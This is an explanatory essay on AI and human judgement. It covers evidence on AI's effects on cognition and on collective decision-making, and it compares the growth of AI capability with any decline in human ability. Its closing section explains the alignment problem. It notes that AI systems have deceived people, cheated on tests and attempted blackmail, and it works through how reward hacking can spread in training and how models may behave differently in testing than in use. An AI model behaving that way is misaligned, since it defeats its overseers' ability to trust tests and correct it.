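Cash and colleagues, who are psychologists, think AI use puts learned skills at much greater risk than basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention. They describe these abilities as "stubbornly resistant to substantial change". Their main evidence comes from brain-training research. People who practise a memory game get better at that game, but hardly any better at other mental tasks. If months of deliberate practice barely improve a person's basic abilities, letting a chatbot write emails probably won't weaken them much either.

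The argument is plausible, but it assumes that if extra mental exercise does little good, losing mental exercise does little harm. A healthy adult who walks everywhere gains little from an extra daily walk but would lose a lot of strength by staying in bed for months. Similarly, people who get plenty of mental exercise from ordinary life might gain little from brain training but lose something if AI took over most of that exercise.

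Research on schooling provides some evidence for this concern. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), whom Cash and colleagues cite, estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Schooling therefore seems to improve general mental performance, even though brain training does not. If chatbots did so much of a child's schoolwork that she missed the equivalent of a year of education, she might lose a similar number of IQ points. Nobody has tested this. Cash and colleagues also say the effects of long-term use, and of use in early childhood, are open questions.

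People could also reason less well even if their basic abilities stayed the same. Checking a statistic and noticing that an argument has skipped a step are partly learned skills. Someone with an excellent working memory who has never practised them may still draw bad conclusions. So even if Cash and colleagues are right about basic abilities, AI could worsen people's reasoning by depriving them of practice.

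The philosopher Andy Clark objects to the idea that thinking should happen inside the head. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* reports his view that human brains specialise in using whatever tools and surroundings are available. Someone with a reliable map on her phone reaches her destination just as well as someone who has memorised the route. This is a good answer to the complaint that losing any skill is bad, since few people regret being unable to navigate by the stars. It works less well for reasoning, because people need some skill of their own to notice when the AI is wrong. They discover a map's mistake when they arrive at the wrong place, but they may take 30 years to discover that an AI gave them bad pension advice.

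In *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) draw on more than 500 studies and conclude that older technologies mainly disrupted how people allocate their mental resources, whereas early findings on generative AI point to a possible erosion of more advanced abilities. They call this erosion "hypothesized". Because they set out to collect risks and negative associations, their review can't show how often AI helps. It also doesn't combine the results into an average effect, as a meta-analysis would.

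A direct test of underlying ability would need many people as well as a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of one IQ point, researchers would need roughly

16 × 15² = 3,600 people

in each group. A reasoning test at the beginning would reduce this number, because researchers could then compare people with their earlier selves. But even the largest experiment by Liu and colleagues had only about 300 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size. The researchers would also have to persuade one group to give up AI for several years, which becomes harder as more schools and employers adopt it.

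### Chatbots in PISA

In 2025, PISA asked 15-year-olds in dozens of countries how they used chatbots for schoolwork. In the average OECD country, 46% of students used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn (OECD), and only 14% had never or almost never used them for any purpose in the survey.

Students who didn't use AI for specific tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an assignment, generally did better in science than those who did. Students who never or almost never used it for such tasks averaged 509, while daily users averaged 481 (Peoples Gazette, 2026). At 20 points a year, that 28-point gap is nearly a year and a half of schooling. When students used AI more generally "to help me learn", weekly users did about as well as non-users with similar family backgrounds, while daily and occasional users did worse.

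Family background doesn't explain why non-users scored higher. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, they tended to come from poorer homes, which normally goes with lower scores. But students may turn to chatbots because they are already struggling with science, and a single survey can't distinguish this from harm caused by AI. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, told students and schools to treat AI as a "scaffold, not a crutch", according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The trials with mathematics students and programmers support this advice better than PISA does.

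About six in ten students said their lessons had included checking the quality of AI-generated information. In announcing the results, the OECD highlighted that frequent AI users who had done such exercises scored slightly higher than those who had not. But students from better-off homes were more likely to receive this teaching. According to a footnote in the OECD's chapter, the average link between these exercises and science scores disappeared after adjusting for the backgrounds of students and schools. Learning to check AI output may still be useful, but the PISA results are not good evidence that it raises science scores.

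Comparisons between countries don't show a clear effect either. AI use varies widely among countries with above-average science scores. Students in Japan and Estonia use chatbots relatively little for schoolwork and do very well. Students in Singapore also do very well, and their government promotes AI in schools.

### What the dates rule out

The declines in Norwegian conscripts' scores and in reading began long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI chatbots can't have started them. The average in science stopped falling just as chatbots spread.

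Chatbots could still have made the later part of the decline in reading worse. Of the 28 points that OECD countries lost in reading between 2015 and 2025, 14 came after 2022. The loss was about two points a year before chatbots and almost five points a year afterwards. If the earlier pace had continued, reading scores would have fallen by only six points between 2022 and 2025, which leaves

14 − 3 × 2 = 8 points

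to explain. Chatbots are one candidate, but lasting effects of the pandemic are another, and it's unclear why chatbots would harm reading so much and leave science scores unchanged. The eight points are better seen as a rough limit on how much chatbots could have added to the earlier trend than as an estimate of what they did.

### Loss of skill as a risk of AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, lists the loss of thinking skills among AI's risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to set their own goals and act on them. On this view, people need competence to act freely, because someone who can't follow the reasons for a decision can't really endorse it, even if they sign it.

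This classification weakens the argument that the danger lies in people rather than machines. If the colonoscopy doctors did lose skill, the tool and the way clinics used it were part of the cause. A fall in human skill would then be one of the ways AI does harm, so it can't be a reason to worry less about AI.

The report cites the colonoscopy study and a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. But the report describes research on AI and critical thinking as "nascent" and notes that few studies have followed people over time. It also discusses a larger concern, that weaker decision-making skills would make people worse at overseeing AI in important sectors, which would let more mistakes through. It calls such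 effects on society "highly speculative".

Liu and colleagues go further and describe their results as evidence for "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that people could slowly lose influence over society as they hand more and more to AI. Their 15-minute experiment with fractions does show that people may stop trying when they lose AI help, which is one step in this process, but it can't show that the rest would follow.

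The remedies discussed in the safety report include lessons in using AI well and "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff still catch the system's errors. A hospital could, for example, have its doctors do some examinations without the tool each month and compare their results. But people hand work to AI because it saves them effort. If an employer makes them work without it, they lose some of that benefit, and many will be tempted to switch the tool back on.

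## Is collective judgement worse than it used to be, or has it always been this fallible?

Nobody has shown that groups and institutions make worse decisions than they did fifty or a hundred years ago. The closest thing to a measurement is a count of words in books and speeches, which shows a shift away from the language of evidence since about 1980, but people's language can change without affecting their decisions. Collective judgement was also worse in the past than it can seem, since governments made some of their most dangerous decisions while intelligence-test scores were rising.

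### Why a group does not judge like its average member

A group can reason much better than its members do alone. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a puzzle about four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the students had to work out which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose the E alone, or the E and the 4. The answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could. Only 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with about three-quarters of groups of five or six. In a group, anyone who sees why the 7 matters can explain it to the rest.

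A group can also fail to use what its members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although each group still had all the facts between them. The students mostly discussed the information they all had.

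Independence matters because separate mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose four engineers estimate the cost of a bridge, and their errors are +20, −15, +5 and −10 million dollars. The average of their estimates is exactly right. Now suppose all four used the same outdated price list for steel, which lowers each estimate by 30 million. Their average is 30 million too low, and asking a hundred more engineers with the same price list would not correct the error.

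In general, if individual errors have a standard deviation of *s* and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the error of the average of *n* estimates has a standard deviation of

*s* × √(1/*n* + *r* × (*n* − 1)/*n*).

With 25 people and an *s* of 10, this gives 2 if their errors are independent and 5.7 if the correlation is 0.3. With a million people and the same correlation, it gives 5.5. Diversity helps because people who use different methods and sources make less similar mistakes. In an experiment with 144 students, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that seeing other people's estimates made the students' estimates more alike but no more accurate.

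Confident people tend to dominate discussions and have more influence on the decision, according to research reviewed in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025). This is useful if they are right. Pairs outperform individuals when both partners report their confidence accurately, but overconfident pairs make more errors.

The rule for reaching a decision can matter as much as the people. Suppose five inspectors examine a cracked bridge, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the crack. If a majority must vote to close the bridge, the chance that they close it is 16%. If any one inspector can close it, the chance is

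1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

If each inspector also has a 5% chance of mistakenly seeing a crack in a sound bridge, the group will close 23% of sound bridges under the second rule, instead of about 0.1%.

A society's decisions could therefore get worse even if everyone reasoned as well as before. In Melumad and Yun's experiment, chatbot users gave more similar advice than Google users did. If millions of people took their facts from the same few chatbots, more of them would make the same mistakes, so fewer mistakes would cancel out.

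### Is there a collective IQ?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a group counterpart of general intelligence (*g*). They assigned 699 people to 192 groups and gave each group a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in their first study and 44% in their second, about as much as *g* does for individuals. In the first study, a group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with how well it then played checkers against a computer.

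Members' average intelligence seemed to matter little, correlating with the factor at only 0.15. Groups whose members were good at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.26), and groups where a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower. If this is right, an organisation could improve its decisions by changing how it runs meetings, without hiring cleverer people. But with 192 groups, the 95% margin on the 0.15 is about 0.14 either way. The true correlation could be as high as 0.29, so the study can't establish that reading emotions matters more than intelligence.

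It's also unclear how much the factor has to do with judgement. In the first study, it correlated most strongly with visual puzzles (0.86) and typing out a text together (0.80), and much more weakly with moral reasoning (0.42) and brainstorming (0.38).

The best evidence for a single factor of collective intelligence is in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. Riedl and colleagues concluded that how a group works together predicts the factor best, followed by the skill of its individual members. However, in *High-performing teams* (2024), Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that Riedl and colleagues included only their own studies, about half of them unpublished, and left out other researchers' work, most of which disagrees with their findings.

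Some of that work suggests that individual intelligence matters a great deal. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and reading emotions had no significant effect. Rowe and colleagues' own experiment favoured two factors over one, though it had only 29 groups. Results for online groups also conflict. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of groups working by text that found no dominant factor, whereas *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports one that explained 41% of the variation among online groups.

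The original researchers have since revised their view. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reports strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, based on a dataset with the same number of studies, groups and people as the 2021 analysis. A hierarchical model can still include a general factor above the three, but a single score would hide differences between the three factors.

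The most important criticism for political decisions may be that the result depends on the kind of task. Rowe and colleagues describe a review that found a single factor only on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, which have one correct answer. On open-ended tasks that involve planning or conflict, the groups that did well varied from task to task. Most of what a parliament does is closer to these open-ended tasks. Nobody has given the same tasks to comparable groups in different decades, so this research can't show whether collective intelligence has risen or fallen.

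### Counting the words of reason

Researchers can't test how well committees reasoned in 1920, so they study what people wrote. In *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021) tracked the 5,000 most common words in English and Spanish through millions of books from 1850 to 2019. They used a statistical method to find groups of words that rose and fell together. One pattern ran from official and scientific words ("report", "committee") to words about personal experience ("angry", "imagine", "smell"). The official and scientific words became more common until about 1980 and then less common, with a faster decline after 2007.

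The researchers also compared words they had chosen to represent rationality, such as "data" and "analysis", with words they had chosen to represent intuition, such as "believe" and "feel". In *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition*, a commentary on the study, Simon DeDeo points out that rationality words outnumbered intuition words by about three to one in 1980, but the two were roughly equal by 2020.

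Part of this fall comes from a change in the books. Scheffer and colleagues estimate that fiction made up about 5% of the collection until 1975 and about 35% in recent years. Suppose that three-quarters of the listed words in non-fiction are rationality words, but only a quarter of those in fiction. With 5% fiction, the ratio of rationality words to intuition words is

(0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25) / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75) = 2.6.

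With 35% fiction, the ratio is 1.4, although neither kind of book has changed. Scheffer and colleagues therefore analysed fiction separately, and found the same reversal in fiction and a smaller one in the remaining books. They also found the reversal in the *New York Times*, but according to DeDeo the ratio there shifted by about 50% instead of by a factor of three.

DeDeo then tried the lists on three more newspapers. In *The Guardian*, rationality words peaked in the 1950s, thirty years too early. In the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and the *Santa Fe New Mexican*, they peaked in the 1980s but declined less than in *The New York Times*. None of the papers showed the faster decline after 2000 that we would expect if social media were the cause.

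Speeches in the US Congress are a more consistent source, because Congress has recorded them throughout. In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied more than eight million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They listed 49 evidence words and 35 intuition words, then used a computer to score each passage by how much closer its words were in meaning to the first list than to the second. The average score rose from the 1940s to a peak in 1975–76 and has since fallen to its lowest level on record, in both parties. In the last session studied, Republicans scored lower than Democrats. Giving every topic equal weight produced a very similar trend, so a change in what Congress talks about is unlikely to explain it.

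The researchers checked the scores against people's ratings of 592 passages. The scores correctly ranked a passage rated as based on evidence against one rated as based on intuition 79% of the time. For passages from 1959 to 2008, the figure was at least 90% in every decade, but in three of the earliest five decades it was about 60%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The fall since the 1970s is therefore better established than the difference between today's speeches and those of the 1890s.

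The word lists are debatable. Aroyehun and colleagues count "lie", "mislead" and "fake news" as intuition words, so a member of Congress who carefully exposes a false statistic may score as intuitive. They count "truth" and "true" as evidence words, while Scheffer and colleagues put both on their intuition list, along with "think". Because the two studies classify "truth" in opposite ways, at least one of them can't be measuring rationality with much precision.

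Another possible explanation, proposed by the linguist Kun Sun, is that written English simply became more conversational. The use of the informal words on his list closely follows the pattern in the books. Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Sun*, answer that formal words had already begun to decline after the Second World War, well before the reversal of about 1980. This weakens Sun's explanation, but a more conversational style could still have contributed.

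Members of Congress had their own reason to speak differently once their debates were televised, starting in 1979 in the House and 1986 in the Senate. Speeches meant for voters at home contain fewer technical details than speeches meant for colleagues, and members may still settle those details in committee.

Word counts can show that the language of evidence has become less common in public, which may matter in itself because voters have less to check when politicians rarely cite evidence. But the counts can't show whether an argument is sound. A statement worded as belief, such as "I believe this dam will fail", may rest on a year of engineering work. DeDeo gives the opposite example of the officials who planned the Vietnam War. They prided themselves on sounding scientific, but their thinking, as the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued, was closer to fantasy. In August 1964, when evidence-based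 language in Congress was near its peak, Congress gave President Johnson wide power to use force in Vietnam, with only two senators voting against it. It did so after reports of two attacks on American ships, one of which almost certainly never happened.

### Old failings

On another view, people have always judged badly in groups, and for the same reasons. They are overconfident, care more about the next election or harvest than about the next generation, fear that restraint will let a rival get ahead, and find good arguments for whatever already suits them. The historian Barbara Tuchman collected examples from Troy to Vietnam in *The March of Folly* (1984). To avoid judging by hindsight, she counted a policy as folly only if people at the time could see that it was harmful and had a workable alternative. But she chose her cases because they ended badly, so they show that folly is old but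 not how common it was.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others say. People would then be biased when they argue for their own side but fairly good at finding flaws in someone else's case. This fits the card puzzle, which groups solve by arguing. If the theory is right, the bias behind self-serving arguments is as old as our species, and changes in schooling over a few decades would not remove it.

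The Cuban missile crisis is a good test of whether rising ability protects a society from bad decisions. By 1962, American test scores had been rising for at least thirty years. In September, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, although it was already doing so. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was just as wrong to think he could install them in secret. At an early meeting, President Kennedy said it was as if the United States had put missiles in Turkey, and an adviser had to remind him that it had done so.

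Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the missile sites and invade Cuba, unaware that Soviet forces there already had nearly a hundred smaller nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. On 27 October, American ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him to surface instead.

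The Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully partly through luck and partly because Kennedy changed how his advisers worked. Eighteen months earlier, he and many of the same advisers had approved a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, which failed within three days. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that advisers had kept their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. In 1962 Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, and had them split into smaller groups and criticise each other's plans. Opinion moved from an air strike to a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. Kennedy's secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey also helped. But the advisers had not become more intelligent in eighteen months, so their ability can't explain why they decided better the second time.

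People with the same weaknesses succeeded with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the danger for the next decade. European governments protected their chemical companies and suspected the Americans of seeking a commercial advantage. As late as 1987, newspapers reported that the US interior secretary preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, though he denied it.

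Twenty-four countries and the European Community nevertheless signed the protocol that September, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier but had not yet agreed on its cause. The treaty therefore required governments to review the limits regularly as the evidence improved. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs and set up a fund to help poorer countries do so. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and according to a scientific assessment for the UN, the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

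An easier problem explains the treaty better than an improvement in people's reasoning does. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, came to support international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible. The limits would impose the same costs on its rivals, so they no longer conflicted with DuPont's self-interest. Average scores in the United States did rise by about 7.5 points between 1962 and 1987 (25 years at 0.3 points a year), but the gains belonged mainly to later birth cohorts, and the people in charge were not young. Ronald Reagan, who supported the treaty, was born six years before Kennedy.

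Two cases can't establish a trend, and the enduring-problems view doesn't rule out a decline, because overconfidence may appear in every century and still be more common in this one. Historians can't measure how common it was in cabinet meetings of 1850. The view does explain how decisions could become more dangerous even if reasoning hasn't declined, since the same mistake does more damage when people have more powerful technology.

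### The case that judgement improved

James Flynn thought that the habits of mind behind the rise in test scores had also improved people's morals. He often told a story about his father, who was born in 1885 and held some racial prejudices. When his sons asked how he would feel if he woke up with black skin, he called the question stupid, because nobody had ever woken up black. His father would not reason from a situation that could not happen. On Flynn's account, people who are used to hypothetical questions find it harder to defend a rule that they would reject if it disadvantaged them.

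In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker presents evidence that violence has declined over centuries, and suggests that a "moral Flynn effect" contributed in recent decades, as people learned to see things from outside their own group. Laws against racial discrimination and new rights for women did spread while IQ scores were rising. Pinker also cites studies in which people who score higher on intelligence tests cooperate more in games where each player is tempted to cheat.

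The timing is a problem for this argument. Murder rates in Western Europe had been falling for centuries before test scores began to rise. In the United States, the murder rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, during some of the best-documented gains in scores. The Second World War began after scores had started to rise in several of the countries that fought it. There has been no comparable war since, but the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) argue that such wars are so rare that seventy years without one is weak evidence of a trend.

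Skill in abstract reasoning can also serve bad ends. The researchers who worried about the birth rates of less able people in the 1930s were highly trained in it, and governments in several countries sterilised people against their will based on similar reasoning. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from favouring their own side, either. Keith Stanovich and colleagues (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, found that people who score highly on intelligence tests evaluate evidence almost as one-sidedly as everyone else. Flynn and Pinker may be right that abstract thinking makes some moral arguments easier to follow, but they have not shown that it made governments or voters wiser overall.

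### Why decline feels obvious

Many people feel sure that things are getting worse, even though the evidence is mixed. In *Kids these days* (2019), the psychologists John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler surveyed 3,458 American adults in five studies. People generally thought that today's children were less intelligent, less respectful and less fond of reading than children used to be. Those who were strong in one of these traits were especially likely to think it had declined. For example, people who scored well on a vocabulary test were more likely to think that children had become less intelligent, and people who recognised the names of many authors were more likely to think that children had stopped enjoying books.

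Protzko and Schooler suspected that adults imagine the children of the past as resembling their present selves, so that well-read adults remember children who liked reading. To test this, they told people at random either that they had done well on the reading test or that they had done badly. People who came to see themselves as less well-read also remembered the children of the past as less keen on reading, so they saw a smaller decline.

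Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found a similar bias in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023). They collected 177 survey questions about whether people were becoming less moral, which pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said yes. They also looked at 107 questions about how people were behaving at the time, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. About 4.5 million Americans answered these between 1965 and 2020, and the answers hardly changed.

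"The illusion of moral decline" attributes the belief that people are becoming less moral to two biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which would make the present look bad, and bad memories lose their sting faster than good ones lose their pleasure, which would make the past look better than it was. If so, the illusion should weaken where people have other information or no memories. As predicted, people did not see the same decline in those they knew personally, or in the years before they were born.

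The flat answers don't prove that behaviour stayed the same, because respondents' standards may have changed. If people had become ruder and everyone had come to expect it, respondents might still say that others treated them with respect. IQ scores have the same problem when the publisher resets the average to 100. Questions about specific acts, such as giving to charity, are less affected than questions about respect.

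A biased impression can also be true. A man who thinks every summer is hotter than the last will be right in a warming climate. What his complaint lacks is value as evidence, since he would have made it anyway. Suppose that people perceive a decline 90% of the time when there is one and 84% of the time when there isn't. If the two cases were equally likely to begin with, hearing that people perceive a decline raises its probability from 50% to only

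0.90 / (0.90 + 0.84) = 52%.

Evidence for or against decline has to come from somewhere else. The adults who thought that children enjoy books less than they used to were biased, but the OECD's surveys did find that 15-year-olds' enjoyment of reading had fallen. Nobody has a comparable survey of collective judgement.

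## Does the danger lie in human judgement rather than in what AI can do?

Human judgement is part of the danger, but the danger is growing mainly because AI is becoming more capable. Nobody has shown that collective judgement has declined, so an argument that depends on a decline has a weak premise. A better argument assumes only that human judgement stays the same while people's tools become more powerful.

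### Two versions of the argument

The decline version runs as follows:

1. How much harm AI does depends on how well people judge what to build, how to use it and when to trust it.
2. People judge these things worse than they used to.
3. So AI is becoming more dangerous, and the cause is a change in people.

The gap version replaces the claim about decline with one about technology:

1. A mistake does more harm when people make it with a more powerful technology.
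2. AI is becoming more powerful much faster than people's judgement is improving.
3. So AI is becoming more dangerous, even if people judge as well as they ever did.

A driver who looks at her phone for two seconds travels 17 metres at 30 kilometres an hour and 67 metres at 120. Her lapse is the same in both cases, but at the higher speed she is much more likely to hit something.

The biologist Edward O. Wilson gave the best-known statement of the gap version at a public discussion in 2009. Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* (2009) reports that, when asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, Wilson said yes, "if we are honest and smart", but added that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". On his account, people's emotions are as old as the species and have not become worse.

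The physicist Max Tegmark describes a "wisdom race" between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He thinks both are growing. Tegmark (2016) explains in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* that people have mostly gained this wisdom by learning from mistakes. For example, they invented fire extinguishers after learning to use fire, and seat belts after building cars. Wisdom could safely lag behind technology as long as no single mistake was too large to recover from. With nuclear weapons or very capable AI, people might not recover from even the first serious mistake.

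The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity survived for some 2,000 centuries, presumably despite plenty of bad decisions, because nobody had the means to destroy it. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next hundred years. He considers AI the largest single source of that risk, at one in ten. These numbers are his personal estimates, but his reason for thinking the risk has risen doesn't depend on them.

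Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the argument to AI in several essays in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that humanity is about to receive enormous power and that it is unclear whether its social and political systems are mature enough to use it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He says that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. A legislature would therefore fall behind even if it worked as well as it did in 1990.

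### Authors who blame people

Some writers think the danger lies in people rather than machines. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it, told UnHerd in 2023 that "humans are definitely responsible". He compared AI to the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. He thought the software was probably useful, and blamed the disasters on how Boeing sold the aircraft and trained pilots, and on its withholding of information. Likewise, he thinks the main danger of AI comes from how people present and deploy it, especially if they treat it as an alien intelligence instead of a tool made from human work.

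Lanier's comparison with Boeing supports his argument less than he suggests. Boeing's software relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly when that sensor failed. People were responsible for that design, but the fault was in the machine as well as in the sales and training. Lanier also calls the threat from AI real and says we could "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code".

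The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 2015 that the real danger was people giving "clueless" machines authority far beyond the machines' competence. His description fits a hospital that trusts a poor diagnostic tool reasonably well. It fits the AI of 2026 less well, because some of the harm now comes from very competent systems. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang said in 2021 that most fears of AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, a view that locates the danger more in institutions than in individual judgement.

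The gap version of the argument only partly supports the claim that the danger lies in people rather than in AI. That claim would require showing that AI's capability makes no difference. But one premise of the gap version is that AI is becoming more powerful, so anyone who accepts the argument also accepts that capability is part of the cause.

### How fast each side is changing

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could manage tasks of about 3.5 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Three years later, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put it at 16 hours or more. That is at least 274 times as long, or about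 8.1 doublings in 36 months, which gives a doubling time of

36 / 8.1 = 4.4 months.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports a similar figure of 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

On the human side, the steepest decline for any kind of ability in the University of Vienna meta-analysis was 1.1 IQ points a decade. At that rate it takes about nine years, or 109 months, to lose one point. In the same time, at the Institute's rate, the length of task that AI can complete would double

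109 / 4.2 = 26 times.

Nobody knows how to convert IQ points into task lengths. But for the decline in IQ to add as much to the danger as the growth in AI capability, losing one IQ point would have to do as much harm as 26 doublings in the length of task AI can do. That is the difference between AI that can do one second of a person's work and AI that can do two years of it without a break. A population with an average IQ of 99 instead of 100 would surely not handle AI that much worse.

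A steeper decline makes little difference to the conclusion. The fall in teenagers' reading scores since 2015 is equivalent to about four IQ points a decade, or one point every two and a half years. In that time, the length of tasks AI can do would double seven times, enough to go from one hour of work to more than three working weeks.

The comparison is limited because METR's tasks are mostly about software, with clear rules for success, and a system that can work ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the trend may slow. Collective judgement can deteriorate much faster than test scores, since a government can close its office of technical experts in a week. The calculation makes it unlikely that a slow decline in average ability is the main cause of the danger, but it can't rule out sudden failures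 by institutions.

### Weaker tools, smaller mistakes

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the power an AI system gives its user or itself matters most. Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that even an AI that obeyed every order could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the danger of technological power "is intrinsic", because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate.

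A simple calculation shows why power can matter more than average judgement. Suppose that one person in a million would kill as many people as possible if they could, and that only 10,000 people have the skill and equipment. The expected number of people both willing and able is

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01,

so probably there is nobody. If AI makes the same thing possible for 100 million people, the expected number is 100. Halving the share of people who are willing would still leave 50. The judgement of the other 99,999,900 makes no difference unless some of them can stop the attackers.

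Nielsen calls a cheap and simple method of causing a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". No such recipe is known. He thinks people will probably find one, but admits that this belief rests partly on an intuition many thoughtful people don't share. He also notes that the danger depends on a society's defences. For example, a virus that is deadly to one population may be harmless to an immune one. People can therefore reduce the danger by developing protection before the threat emerges. Doing so takes judgement, but it is necessary only because the technology confers power.

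### An unsolved technical problem

Even if everyone who builds AI were honest and careful, they could still lose control of it, because nobody knows how to train a system to reliably do what its developers intend. Amodei describes training as "more an art than a science" and closer to growing something than to building it. He rejects as too theoretical the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. But he also rejects the claim that training AI to follow instructions prevents it from becoming dangerous, since systems trained that way have deceived people, cheated on tests and attempted blackmail.

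One source of the problem is that developers can reward only what they can measure. For example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, and training can encourage it even when nobody intends it to.

For example, suppose that a system cheats in 5% of its attempts at some hard problems. Honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, while cheating earns the reward 50% of the time. If the system learns to imitate whatever earned a reward, the share of cheating in the next round will be

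(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 21%.

After one more round it will be 57%. Real training is more gradual, and careful developers look for cheating and penalise it. But more capable systems cheat in more complicated ways, so developers who take the same amount of care catch less of it.

Testing has a similar limit. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous failure, its developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system just under that rate could fail nearly 300 times a day if people gave it a million tasks daily. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests, and Amodei notes that AI models are known to behave differently in different circumstances.

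### The choice to build

Those who blame human judgement can reasonably reply that if nobody can make a powerful system reliably safe, building one anyway is a decision that people could make differently. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly agrees. He objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of causing disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

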